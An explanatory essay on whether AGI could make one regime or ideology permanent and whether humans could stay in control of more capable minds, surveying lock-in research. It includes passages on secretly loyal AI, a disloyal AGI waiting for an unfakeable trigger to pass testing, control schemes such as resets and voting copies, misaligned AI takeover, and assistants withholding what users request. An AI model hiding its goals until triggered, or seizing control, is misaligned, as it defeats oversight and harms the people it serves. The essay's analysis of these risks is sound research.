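# Could advanced AI make one human order permanent and block the way to superhuman minds?

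## The question and its terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Every ruler so far has depended on soldiers, clerks and heirs to do the work of ruling, and these people had their own wishes and eventually died. For about two decades, philosophers and AI researchers have argued over whether advanced technology, especially AGI, could end that dependence and let some group of people make its rule, or the ideology it rules by, permanent. A related debate is about whether humanity as a whole could stay in charge of minds more capable than its own, and whether it should.

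One imagined case is relevant to both debates. A government successfully trains an AGI to pursue its official doctrine. The government gives the AGI command of the police, the army and the country's data centres. It then forbids anyone to build a stronger system and has the AGI enforce the ban.

No government has an AI like this, but Chinese law has a precedent for only the first step, in which a state writes its doctrine into the requirements for AI. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require AI services to "Uphold the Core Socialist Values" and prohibit content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system. The rules don't put AI in command of anything. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt companies and institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the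 public.

### Two senses of human hegemony

There are two questions here: whether the rulers in this case could stay in power over other people permanently, and whether humans could stay in power over more capable minds permanently. "Human hegemony", meaning human rule that no rival can challenge, can describe either, so a writer who uses the phrase has to say which.

The answers can differ. A rival faction could overthrow the rulers and take over their obedient AGI, which would end one group's rule over other people but leave humans in control of AI. Or the AGI could defeat every human opponent but turn out to have goals of its own, in which case the rulers would lose power along with everyone they had ruled.

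People can also want human rule over AI without wanting a few humans to hold power over the rest. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman published on 30 November 2026, proposes limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". It also defends individual freedom and praises competition for helping to prevent a concentration of power. Human rule over AI could also end without a coup or a revolt of the machines. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states have served people only because they needed people to take part. As AI gradually replaces that participation, humans could irreversibly lose their influence.

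The ban on stronger systems connects the two questions because it both protects the rulers from human rivals who might build a better AI and keeps more capable minds from being created. But it prevents those minds only if the rulers obey it themselves. A government that exempts its own laboratories may secure its rule over other people but lose control of AI when it trains its next system.

The doctrine might also outlive the people who wrote it. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a world power that builds an AGI to enforce a constitution indefinitely. MacAskill thinks the persistence of values matters much more than the persistence of any particular leader or regime. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) also treats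 concentration of power and the entrenchment of values as linked but separate. If the ministers in the opening case all died and the AGI went on enforcing their doctrine, a human ideology would rule without a human ruler. It is arguable whether that would still count as human hegemony, but it would certainly be permanent in the way that worries people.

### Aligned with whom?

The definition of AGI at the head of this section follows Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, the most detailed treatment of the subject. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues use the term more loosely in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), applying it to systems that can automate most of the tasks humans perform. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman base their argument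 on AI of roughly human level and regard superintelligence as unimportant to it. If they are right, a regime could make itself permanent with AGI alone. Whether humans can stay in power over more capable minds becomes a hard question mainly once superintelligence exists or someone can build it.

Alignment means making an AI pursue the goals that someone intends for it, so the term is incomplete until one says whose goals. The economist Anton Korinek and his co-author Avital Balwit (2022) distinguish two kinds in *Aligned with Whom?* An AI has direct alignment when it pursues its operator's goals, "irrespective of whether it imposes externalities on other parties" (externalities are costs or benefits to third parties). It has social alignment when its goals fit those of society more broadly and take into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

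Two of their examples show the difference between direct and social alignment. Ted builds a program to screen job applications and leaves race out of the training data, but the program infers race from names and addresses and makes biased choices. This is a failure of direct alignment, because Ted wanted unbiased choices. Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, learns that it is polarising them, and changes nothing. The system does what Mark wants but harms society, so this is a failure of social alignment.

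The AGI in the opening case is like Mark's system, but backed by an army. Korinek and Balwit break direct alignment into steps. The operator works out what it wants and conveys this to the AI, which turns the goal into the right actions. Suppose the government gets every step right. For a believer in a banned religion, or a historian whose findings contradict the doctrine, that success is the problem, because a less reliable system would leave them some freedom. In this sense, an AI faithful to a narrow ideology is aligned with its owners and misaligned with everyone else, and better engineering would not help. Korinek and Balwit trace most social failures to conflicts between individual and group goals, and they look to governance, meaning laws, norms and markets, to settle them. In the opening case, the government that would have to provide this governance is also the AI's operator.

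"Owners" is also ambiguous. Korinek and Balwit treat whoever creates, operates and controls an AI as a single operator, though they acknowledge that in practice these may be different parties. Within a government, the president, the defence ministry and a laboratory may want different things. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn that AI systems could be openly loyal to one leader, or secretly loyal to someone while appearing to serve the law. An AGI that seems aligned with the state might be aligned with one official inside it. It might also be aligned with nobody. "Misaligned AI" usually means AI whose goals differ from those its makers or owners intended.

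### Singletons and lock-in

The oldest technical term in the debate is "singleton", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. The term is deliberately broad. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone adopts and enforces. Bostrom thought singletons could be good, bad or neutral.

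The government in the opening case would run a singleton only if no foreign state could threaten it. Otherwise it might be what Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call a dominant institution, a body that has uncontested military and economic power, at least for now, and aims to keep it. Such an institution might be able to fend off every challenge, but unlike a singleton, it doesn't have that ability by definition.

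This permanence is called lock-in, but the term has several meanings. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), for example, uses it for the irreversible entrenchment of a belief, and models humans and AI systems that trust each other so much that they settle on a falsehood together. Writers on the long-run future use it for something larger, which they have defined in three main ways.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord treats lock-in as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. This is close to the everyday meaning, but it excludes what may be the most likely version of the opening case. In that version, the ministers could amend the doctrine at any time and the AGI would obey, but they never do, because they believe in it and choose successors who believe in it too. The doctrine lasts a million years even though changing it is always possible. MacAskill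 counts scenarios like this, where the powerful could change course but won't, among the central ones that a definition should capture. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have a related complaint. A claim that change is impossible has to specify for whom and with what options, which is hard to do for AIs that were built to dislike change. For example, it is unclear whether an AGI is "able" to abandon a doctrine it was made to want.

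*Value lock-in notes*, by the physicist Riedel (2021), had earlier offered a narrower definition. Values are locked in when an AGI singleton holds them and they stay stable over time, and the lock-in is global if it extends to all life that originates on Earth. This definition handles the case of the contented ministers, provided that their regime and its AGI govern the world, because it requires stability, not proof that change is impossible. But it excludes every world that no single agency controls. MacAskill describes two such worlds that might still be very hard to change. In one, rival countries bind themselves with a treaty that AGIs enforce on both sides. In the other, star systems are so much easier to defend than to conquer that whoever settles them first keeps them. Riedel's definition also excludes lasting outcomes that do not embody anyone's values, such as human extinction.

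In their joint essay, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in by uncertainty, and require neither a singleton nor that change be impossible. A feature of the world is locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and only a much smaller set of outcomes has any real probability afterwards. These probabilities are the estimates of an imaginary, extremely well-informed observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours. Suppose that before the AGI goes into service, this observer would give each of twenty rival ideologies a 5% chance of shaping the far future, and a year later would give the government's doctrine 90%. Under this definition, something has locked in during that year, even if the regime's own citizens think it is unstable.

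Their main concern is a special case, global value lock-in, after which all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than they might have ended up adopting before, and none is likely to adopt any from outside it. The lock-in need not be eternal. One that lasted a billion years and ended on contact with an alien civilisation would still qualify.

This definition doesn't require anything to stay fixed. MacAskill gives the example of the United States and China competing to become the dominant power after the arrival of aligned superintelligence. The outcome could determine a good deal about how the future goes, even if the winner's system of government might later change dramatically. MacAskill calls the definition the best available but points out that it is imprecise, because nobody has specified how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a drop is "significant". He prefers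 to speak of persistent path-dependence, meaning effects that could easily have gone otherwise and that then last about as long as civilisation does.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit to a more troubling gap in their definition, which does not distinguish a dictator who rashly fixes a first guess about the ideal society from a thoughtful society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, though it remains willing to. The definition also doesn't specify who the "powerful actors" are. A misaligned AI that took over and kept its goals would bring about global value lock-in just as surely as the government's doctrine would. The definition therefore covers both rule over other people and rule over AI, and cannot be used to tell which has become permanent.

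### How the debate developed, and where it divides

Bostrom's note is a write-up of informal remarks from 2002. AI is one of several technologies it discusses, alongside surveillance, lie detection, mind control and molecular nanotechnology, and Bostrom concluded that a singleton, once formed, "might be perpetually stable". Riedel's later notes and the longer essay that followed focus on AGI. In 2025 Davidson and colleagues examined who might seize power. Most recently, in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimated about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what its controllers intend. The figure rests largely on gut estimates, as nonplus acknowledges.

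Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it feasible for a regime to last at least millions of years, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up the necessary institution. They do not claim that anyone will do so. Others doubt that any regime would last that long. Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI may make this the most important century in history, but in *Weak point in "most important century"* he concedes that the case for lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy" and notes that the blog Overcoming Bias had criticised it. Davidson and colleagues worry about capture, in which a government, a faction within it or a company's leaders gain sole command of AGI for their own ends. This concern is nearer-term and does not depend on whether a regime could last for millions of years.

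Human rule over AI divides people differently, because they disagree about whether it would be good. Succession is a transition in which AI or other posthuman minds take over from humans as the main shapers of the future. *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, 2026) accuses utilitarians at AI companies of imagining a cosmos full of blissful AIs and being willing to risk human extinction for it. Utilitarians judge actions by the total well-being they produce. Someone who hopes for succession would see permanent human rule over AI as an enormous loss, while Hendrycks sees giving up that rule as the danger.

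Much of the rest depends on whether rulers could control the AI that serves them. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines. The dominance doctrine holds that the first actor to build superintelligence will gain overwhelming power over all others, while the extinction doctrine holds that humanity will lose control of it. The two largely agree on how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but disagree about whether its operators can control it. Under the replacement doctrine, AI will take over much human work without giving anyone the means to defeat every rival, which makes the opening case much weaker. If alignment fails and people keep building more capable systems anyway, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect misaligned AI to end up ruling the world, and they think a return to ordinary human politics is unlikely.

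The ban raises a practical dispute about whether controlling chips and data centres could hold back stronger systems, and for how long. People also disagree about how much weight a permanent regime should get compared with risks such as extinction, and about what to do in advance. On the last question, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that preventing bad values from ever becoming permanent may itself require making something else permanent.

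## The case that AGI could make a regime or ideology permanent

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the most detailed case for permanence. It concerns human hegemony in the first sense, the lasting rule of some people, or of their doctrine, over everyone else. They argue that a regime that lasted for millions of years would need a faithful record of its goals, staff who continued to share them, and the ability to survive disasters and enemies. They think AGI could provide all three.

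### Storing the doctrine

The government in the opening case could write its doctrine down, but a text can't cover every situation, and later readers may disagree about what it meant. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest storing a mind instead. This could be a brain emulation, which is a working digital copy of a particular person. More likely, it would be an AGI that had spent a long time going through borderline cases with the founders. If someone invented a form of worship two centuries later that the doctrine didn't mention, officials could start up the stored mind, describe the practice and ask whether the ban covers it.

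A stored mind is a digital file, which can become corrupted over time. The standard remedy is to keep several copies of every bit and regularly reset them all to the majority value. In a discussion of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one of its authors calculated how well this would protect a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data for a billion years. At a typical error rate for computer memory, a single bit with no backup would have about a 0.4% chance of surviving unchanged. With three copies of each bit and daily resets, the petabyte would still accumulate roughly a million errors. With five copies, the whole petabyte would have a 99.99% chance of surviving intact.

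Majority voting only protects against independent errors, and a meteorite that lands on a data centre hits every copy inside it. So the regime also has to keep copies around the world and replace any it loses. Five sites would bring the total to 25 times the original storage. That would be a heavy burden for everything a civilisation records, but a small one for the minds of a few decision-makers. With these safeguards, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could erase the doctrine.

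### Staff who go on believing it

Someone also has to act on the preserved doctrine. In the scenario Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe, AGI does every job the regime needs to survive, from commanding the army to generating electricity. The AGI would have to be aligned with the regime's goals, and they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to achieve this. But they argue that such a regime would need only an easy version of alignment. Human-level AI would be enough, and the regime could use slow and expensive methods because it could ban faster competitors. The AGI's values also wouldn't have to match the founders' exactly. The founders might prefer a close match that never changes to a long line of human successors, each a little less faithful than the last.

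Even an AGI that starts out loyal has to learn about a changing world, and learning might alter what it wants. This is value drift, an unintended change over time in the values that an agent or institution acts on. An AGI's values might be mixed up with its habits, intuitions and beliefs, as human values seem to be, rather than kept in a separate file that the regime could protect. The concepts in the regime's doctrine could also shift. An AGI told to protect "the family" might not know what to do once people can copy themselves.

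The first defence is to reset systems often. The regime could restore a police AGI to a thoroughly tested state every week, before it has had time to change much. For work that needs long experience, such as research, the regime would have less experienced copies supervise the more experienced ones and approve each new design. For the most important decisions, it would start several fresh copies of the original mind, give each the evidence in a different order, let them argue, and take a majority vote.

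Voting greatly reduces errors when mistakes are random. Suppose each of three copies has a 1% chance of reaching the wrong verdict, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if two or all three copies err, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. With five copies, the probability is about 0.001%.

But copies of one mind are far from independent judges. An argument that misleads one of them may well mislead them all, in which case the vote leaves the error at 1%. One forum commenter illustrated this objection with a civilisation that has locked in the goal of maximising pleasure. One of its AIs finds a seemingly convincing argument that a new design would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument exploits a flaw in reasoning that all the civilisation's AIs share, so they adopt a design that serves some other end. The commenter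 doubted that anyone could build a filter to block every argument of this kind.

The author who replied largely conceded the point for civilisations that want to keep thinking about their values, but said that a regime that doesn't could be "unreasonably conservative", with most of its AIs doing narrow jobs, a few working on engineering, and none touching anything resembling ethics. The author added that this seemed like a bad idea. The essay goes further and considers a regime that halts philosophy altogether, or even all technological progress. A doctrine that could not survive scrutiny might then last because nobody was allowed to scrutinise it. The commenter responded that if the only workable method of lock-in destroys 99% of what the future could have been worth, that loss is more important to know about than the method's feasibility.

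Deliberate disloyalty is a harder problem than drift. Testers can put an AI through thousands of simulated crises, but a disloyal one could wait for a signal they can't fake, such as the prime factors of an enormous number, which are easy to check but extremely hard to find. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would supervise any system that meets an input unlike anything in its tests, and they hope that tools for reading an AI's internal computations would expose the plan earlier. Their argument depends heavily on their judgement that a regime willing to pay for sufficiently transparent AGI could more likely than not develop it.

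### Disasters and rivals

Natural disasters are a minor threat by comparison. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite Ord's estimate that all natural risks together have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying civilisation this century. Asteroids and supervolcanoes mainly threaten people by filling the sky with dust and killing crops, which AGIs running on nuclear power wouldn't need.

Human opponents could not bring the regime down by going on strike, because it would not depend on their work. They would have to attack it, and it could assign an AGI to watch each of them. The essay estimates that renting eight high-end chips, which together may have as much computing power as a human brain, cost about $10 an hour in 2022, and it predicts that the price will fall a long way. It argues that such close surveillance would probably be unnecessary. A regime with overwhelming military power would mainly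 have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction and from leaving for parts of space it did not yet control. It could even let its subjects vote on policy, since preventing a revolution doesn't require preventing every change. The essay's least certain claims are about cybersecurity, because one successful hack might do more damage to a centralised world than to a divided one.

A human-level AGI would make a poor guard for human hegemony in the second sense, the rule of humans over more capable minds, because it may not understand what a much more capable AI is doing. The regime might therefore need to ban stronger AI, as in the opening case, just to keep its guards effective.

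### How confident the authors are

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are confident that AGI could store a regime's values and defend it against disasters and rivals. They are less certain that the AGI could be aligned and drift prevented. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift.

They are most confident about a civilisation that lasts for millions of years on Earth, because it could survive without further technological progress. A regime that aims for billions or trillions of years would need such progress to leave the planet before the Sun makes it uninhabitable. It might also meet stronger aliens, and it would have to survive any unknown physical dangers. Setting aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and that the arguments robustly support a probability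 of at least 20%.

These are probabilities that such a regime is possible, given AGI, and are little guide to whether anyone will build one. The paper allows that almost nobody may want an institution whose goals they could not later change, and that every society that reflects seriously on ethics might end up with similar values. In that case, a regime could keep an arbitrary doctrine only by refusing to reflect.

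Still, they see several motives for trying. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every god but one and gave his monuments names that promised they would stand forever. After his death the old religion returned and people demolished many of the monuments. A ruler with the same ambitions today could leave an AGI behind to guard his. Ordinary caution might also be motive enough. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI is likely to compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years, and leaders who merely wanted to stay in office through such a decade might need far stronger controls than any government has now. Once they had built these expensive controls, keeping them running for longer might cost little.

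### Rulers who do not die and subjects who approve

MacAskill accepts this argument and adds to it. In his version, the AGI that enforces the constitution oversees police and military AIs that are themselves built to obey it. The regime keeps the original AGI in storage and periodically reloads it to check that the working copies still interpret the constitution as it does. He compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant. AGIs could enforce a treaty between two countries in the same way, if each country could verify what the other's AIs were built to do.

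Death has always weakened the hold of old values, but advanced medicine or digital minds could also keep rulers alive indefinitely. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. The example is weak because, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out, human goals are partly self-centred, so copies of one person can come into conflict, each seeking its own happiness. For this reason, among others, they expect newly designed AGI to serve a regime better than copied humans.

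Immortality matters more as a motive. A dictator who expects to be alive in a thousand years could want the regime to last that long for purely selfish reasons, whereas a mortal one would need some ideological reason to care.

MacAskill also thinks the dystopia to worry about is one whose population sincerely supports the regime, not one whose population secretly hates it, as in fiction. After AGI, most new minds will probably be artificial, and whoever designs them can choose their preferences, and perhaps those of human children too. A dictator could fill the world with subjects who sincerely approve of him, and would then have no need to watch them. This would not help him take power, since the people already alive would not have been designed to approve of him, but it would make power much easier to keep. A milder version needs no dictator. If moral progress happens partly because each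 generation's values differ somewhat from its parents', then well-meaning parents and companies could end it by designing their successors to share their own morals. A believer who could edit his own mind might even make his faith immune to evidence, to prove his devotion.

A regime could become permanent without dominating the world. If defending territory is much easier than conquering it (defence-dominance), several regimes could each last indefinitely behind their own borders. In the past, defences such as castles and trenches gave only a temporary advantage, because attackers eventually found ways to overcome them. MacAskill thinks that widespread settlement of space could make the advantage permanent, if star systems turn out to be strongly defence-dominant. The race to claim those systems could start soon after AI begins to accelerate technology. He estimates that the Sun gives off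 enough energy in minutes or hours to send small, very fast probes to every star system in the galaxy.

Defence-dominance matters because Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's argument assumes that an institution already dominates the world. In the forum discussion, one of them agreed that competition between several powers could prevent lock-in in practice. The same author also saw a real chance that the competitors would agree on a permanent compromise, or that each would make itself stable behind strong defences, but admitted that this was hard to argue for forcefully.

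### Lock-in escape velocity

All these mechanisms need technology that doesn't exist. MacAskill argues that a regime could start without it and extend its hold on power one period at a time. Suppose the leaders of a world government can be fairly sure of staying in power for ten years. They could use those years to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

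A regime could last forever if its risk of falling kept shrinking fast enough. Suppose it has a 5% chance of falling in its first term, and that chance halves in every later term. Its chance of never falling is 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 and so on, which comes to about 90%. Nearly all the risk is in the early terms, so a regime that survives its first five has a 99.7% chance of lasting forever.

If the chance of falling stays at 5% per term, the regime's chance of survival drops below one half in the fourteenth term, is about 0.6% after the hundredth, and tends to zero. So the argument for permanence requires the chance of falling to keep declining, and to do so fast enough. If it were 5% in the first term, half that in the second, a third of the original 5% in the third, and so on, the regime would still be certain to fall eventually, although its chance of survival would take more than half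 a million terms to reach one half.

Lasting forever is a much stricter requirement than lasting a very long time. In MacAskill's example, each term is twice as long as the one before. On that schedule, even a regime with a constant 5% risk of ending each term would have a better than 40% chance of lasting a million years, since seventeen terms would cover that span. But for the risk per term to stay constant, the risk per year would have to halve with every term.

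A regime's risk of collapse could fall over time because its rulers can spend each term improving their surveillance and their AGI. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman similarly say that a regime could become more stable gradually, learning as it goes. MacAskill adds that discoveries would eventually run out, ending the upheavals that new technology causes. But some dangers may not shrink however long the rulers work on them. If a regime eliminated every threat except one with a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying it each century, its chance of survival would fall to one half after about 690,000 years. A reasoning flaw shared by all its AIs could be such a danger, and the rulers would have no way of knowing how large the danger was.

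If the idea is right, the point of no return could come long before anyone has the means to make a regime permanent. MacAskill thinks the American founders may already have passed it, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds its liberal values into the institutions that follow. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* (2025) adds that entrenchment can become deeper as well as longer-lasting. A group that starts without a grand plan might at first secure only its own position and later fix particular laws or values. The same process could also serve good ends. For example, a one-month pause in AI development might give leaders enough time to see that they need another month.

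### Entrenchment that nobody plans

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also suspect that the world's values might stabilise without much effort if people stopped dying, technology stopped changing and AGI could be easily aligned with any goal. Other researchers have looked for a process that could begin much earlier, in the ordinary use of chatbots. The language model behind a chatbot learns opinions from people and repeats them to other people, whose writing then trains the next model.

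In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues describe this loop mathematically. A group of people in the model try to estimate an unknown number. At every step, each person makes a fresh, imperfect measurement and also consults an AI, which pools everyone's estimates into its own. The people treat the AI as an independent source, although its estimate already includes their own earlier ones. They therefore count those earlier estimates twice, become more confident, and pass that confidence back to the AI.

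Whether this does lasting harm depends on the quantity (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, where N − 1 is the number of users, λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each user's stated confidence, and λ₂ is the weight each user gives to the AI's. If the quantity is 1 or less, everyone converges on the truth. If it is more than 1, they are certain to settle on a false answer, because the echoed confidence multiplies while the evidence from measurements only adds up. With 100 users, this happens if both weights exceed 0.1. In numerical tests, the groups approached the truth at 0.9, and every run ended at a false value at 1.1.

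The threshold is low, but it depends on the assumption that people trust the AI just as much however badly its answer fits their own measurements. Qiu and colleagues mention fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion as possible counterforces. They also note that people may give less weight to a source that pools the views of millions of strangers than to a conversation with a few friends.

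They then replaced the numbers with opinions. A small language model played a hundred people with views on a contested question from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the simulated people consulted an "authority", which was the same model summarising what they all believed. The experiment was run on four questions, and each time the group ended up close to one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the simulated people received no new evidence about the questions, so nothing could have corrected them.

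The evidence from real users is weaker. Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of conversations between about 167,000 people and a website that gave access to ChatGPT, to measure the variety of users' ideas about morality, politics and religion. Over the year, variety fell among people talking to GPT-4 and rose among those talking to GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards on each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, as the hypothesis predicts. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers say they aren't sure why the drops occurred. Even if the updates caused them, people writing about a narrower range of ideas is very different from a belief becoming impossible to dislodge.

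*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) considers personal assistants that learn what their users value. The three Google DeepMind researchers worry that such an assistant may be faithful to values its user no longer holds. They simulated 1,000 people, each with an assistant. Each person's values are a point in a 60-dimensional space, as is the set of values that best suits current conditions, which drifts over time. At every step, four forces move a person's values: random exploration, the influence of friends, learning from the environment, and a pull towards the assistant's picture of the person. That picture is always out of date because it is a running average of the person's past values.

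For one person with one assistant, the equations have an exact solution. If conditions drift at a steady speed, the person ends up behind by (α + λ)/(λw) steps' worth of drift, where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast the assistant updates its picture, and w is how fast the person learns from the environment. At the model's standard settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05), the person is 40 steps behind, compared with 20 without the assistant's pull. Raising the pull to 0.5 increases the lag to 120 steps. In this model, any pull increases the lag, though the increase is smaller when the assistant updates faster.

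In this solution, however, the assistant only delays the change in the person's values, which move as fast as conditions do and stay a constant distance behind them. If conditions stop changing, the assistant's picture of the person catches up, its pull disappears, and the person's values end up where they would have gone without the assistant. Tomašev and colleagues describe a simulated population with strong assistants as trapped after a sudden shock, but that run ended 120 steps after the shock, which is too soon to tell a trap from a long delay.

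A version in which institutions follow public opinion comes closer to real entrenchment. When assistants slow people's change, institutions also change more slowly, which gives people less reason to change. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation" and derive a formula for how fast society as a whole moves. If institutions adapt to people as fast as people learn from their environment, society moves at half the speed of outside change when assistants exert no pull. It slows to a third of the speed of outside change with the standard settings and a seventh with the strong pull, but it doesn't stop.

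Some users already complain that AI assistants hold them to their past. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) collected 109 English-language reports, nearly all of them online posts, about assistants that acted on earlier conversations or an established relationship with the user. In some, the assistant questioned or withheld what the user was now asking for. The researchers searched for such complaints, so the collection can't show how common they are. AI may also change what people value. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that talking to language models shifts people's priorities towards personal concerns, but only temporarily. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) calls the long-run effects of such feedback on human behaviour "genuinely unknown".

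The DeepMind model also assumes that the drift is always in a good direction. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that if society were sliding towards persecuting a minority, an assistant that held people to their older values might protect that minority. Nobody in the simulated population is born or dies, so the researchers limit their conclusions to changes within a single generation. This leaves out new generations of young people, who have no past values for an assistant to preserve.

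## The case that no regime or set of values would last

Every regime in history has fallen or changed its beliefs, except those too recent to have done so. Sceptics doubt that AGI would end this pattern. Their case, like the case for permanence, is mainly about human hegemony in the first sense, meaning the rule of some people, or of their doctrine, over everyone else. The economist Robin Hanson makes it most directly in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* on the blog Overcoming Bias. He argues that immortality would not give a ruler stable values or control of the world.

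### Things that never die still change

Nations, cities, clubs and firms can outlive all their members, but their values still change. People change their values within a single lifetime. Software doesn't age, but Hanson points out that it also changes and "rots", becoming less reliable as people modify it and the systems around it change. An AGI might be different if its values sat in a separate module that nothing else in its mind could disturb, but Hanson sees many good reasons to doubt this.

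These examples show that immortality is not enough to make a regime last, which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would accept. Their case depends on resetting and supervising AGIs as well as keeping them alive. No nation has been able to restore its founders regularly from a saved copy, but a stored program that nobody edits will be the same a century later. Hanson's examples are therefore strong evidence that a regime would not last if its rulers merely stopped dying, but much weaker evidence if it regularly reset its AGI staff to their original state.

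The harder problem is that the world would keep changing around the preserved minds. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons*, a 2023 magazine essay, argues that successful values undermine themselves by changing the conditions in which they made sense. Its example is American liberty, a clear idea in the 18th century that, according to the essay, has since become partly ambiguous and partly harmful through its own success. Even if that verdict is wrong, an AGI built to guard the founders' idea of liberty would have to decide what the idea implies for social networks and gene editing. It would first have to learn two centuries of history, which might change its judgement. A regime could avoid this problem only by choosing to stagnate.

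Palladium also argues that taking over the world would destroy whoever did it, because minds and states hold together only while they face resistance from outside. It says that once a regime has no serious enemy, its army, intelligence agencies, industries and large cities compete with one another for resources, even if they all agree on ultimate values. A dictator who tries to manage all these conflicts either loses touch with them or takes on so many that he can no longer act coherently.

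The argument applies better to human institutions than to AGIs. A general fights for the army's budget partly because his career depends on it. Copies of an AGI would have no such stake if they shared a goal and did not care which of them achieved it, though they could still disagree about facts or interpret the goal differently. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that a regime with a complicated doctrine should have all its AGIs defer to a central interpreter, because if each AGI kept its own version, the versions might diverge and bring the AGIs into conflict. To avoid relying on a single interpreter, they would use several, which would settle their differences before issuing a ruling.

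The essay also makes a mathematical argument. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent twenty years looking for an AI design that would provably keep its goals as it improved itself, and they did not find one. Palladium connects this failure to results such as Gödel's incompleteteness theorems, which imply that no consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency. This is the weakest part of the essay's case, because a regime doesn't need proof that its AGIs will stay loyal. It needs only a low enough chance that they won't, and testing could provide that even where proof is impossible.

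The essay also makes an exception for values that come directly from a system's need to survive and spread. These can be stable, although even this stability often breaks down. A ruling group that had abandoned every principle except staying in power might therefore outlast one with a real ideology.

### Why past regimes fell

*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that every past totalitarian regime succumbed to external forces, internal resistance or value drift. North Korea's has survived so far. In a 2005 post on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether the short lives of these regimes were "inherent or accidental". Permanent tyranny is a serious worry only if they were accidental, because future rulers might then learn how to avoid the same end. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could weaken or remove each of four causes of past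 instability: ageing and death, revolt, new technology and foreign intervention.

Caplan thinks death was by far the most important source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives and began moving towards a market economy. Caplan concludes that "succession is the key to longevity", and that the great technological danger is anything that solves the problem of succession.

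It is less clear why the successors were milder. A contributor to Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6* suggests that a ruthless founder eliminates everyone who is nearly as ruthless, leaving only more moderate people to take over. A family dynasty like North Korea's could avoid this by choosing an equally brutal heir, though another contributor doubts that dynasties are good at choosing one. The historian Joseph Torigian disputes the conventional account of both successions. He thinks Nikita Khrushchev and Deng won through the means named in the title of his book, *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, which *A Hard Act to Follow* (2023) introduces. Torigian agrees that both men were more reform-minded than their predecessors. But if they won through personal prestige and force, a different winner might have kept the old policies,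 and a leader's death creates only a chance of reform.

Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thinks death matters much less in ending a dictator's rule. In a podcast interview, *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he describes fitting a statistical model to databases of political leaders to see how age affects their risk of losing power. Authoritarian leaders in the data held power for about twelve years on average. When he modelled them as not ageing, they lasted only about four years longer. Sandberg says that few dictators die at home in bed and that most fall to the dangerous people they surround themselves with.

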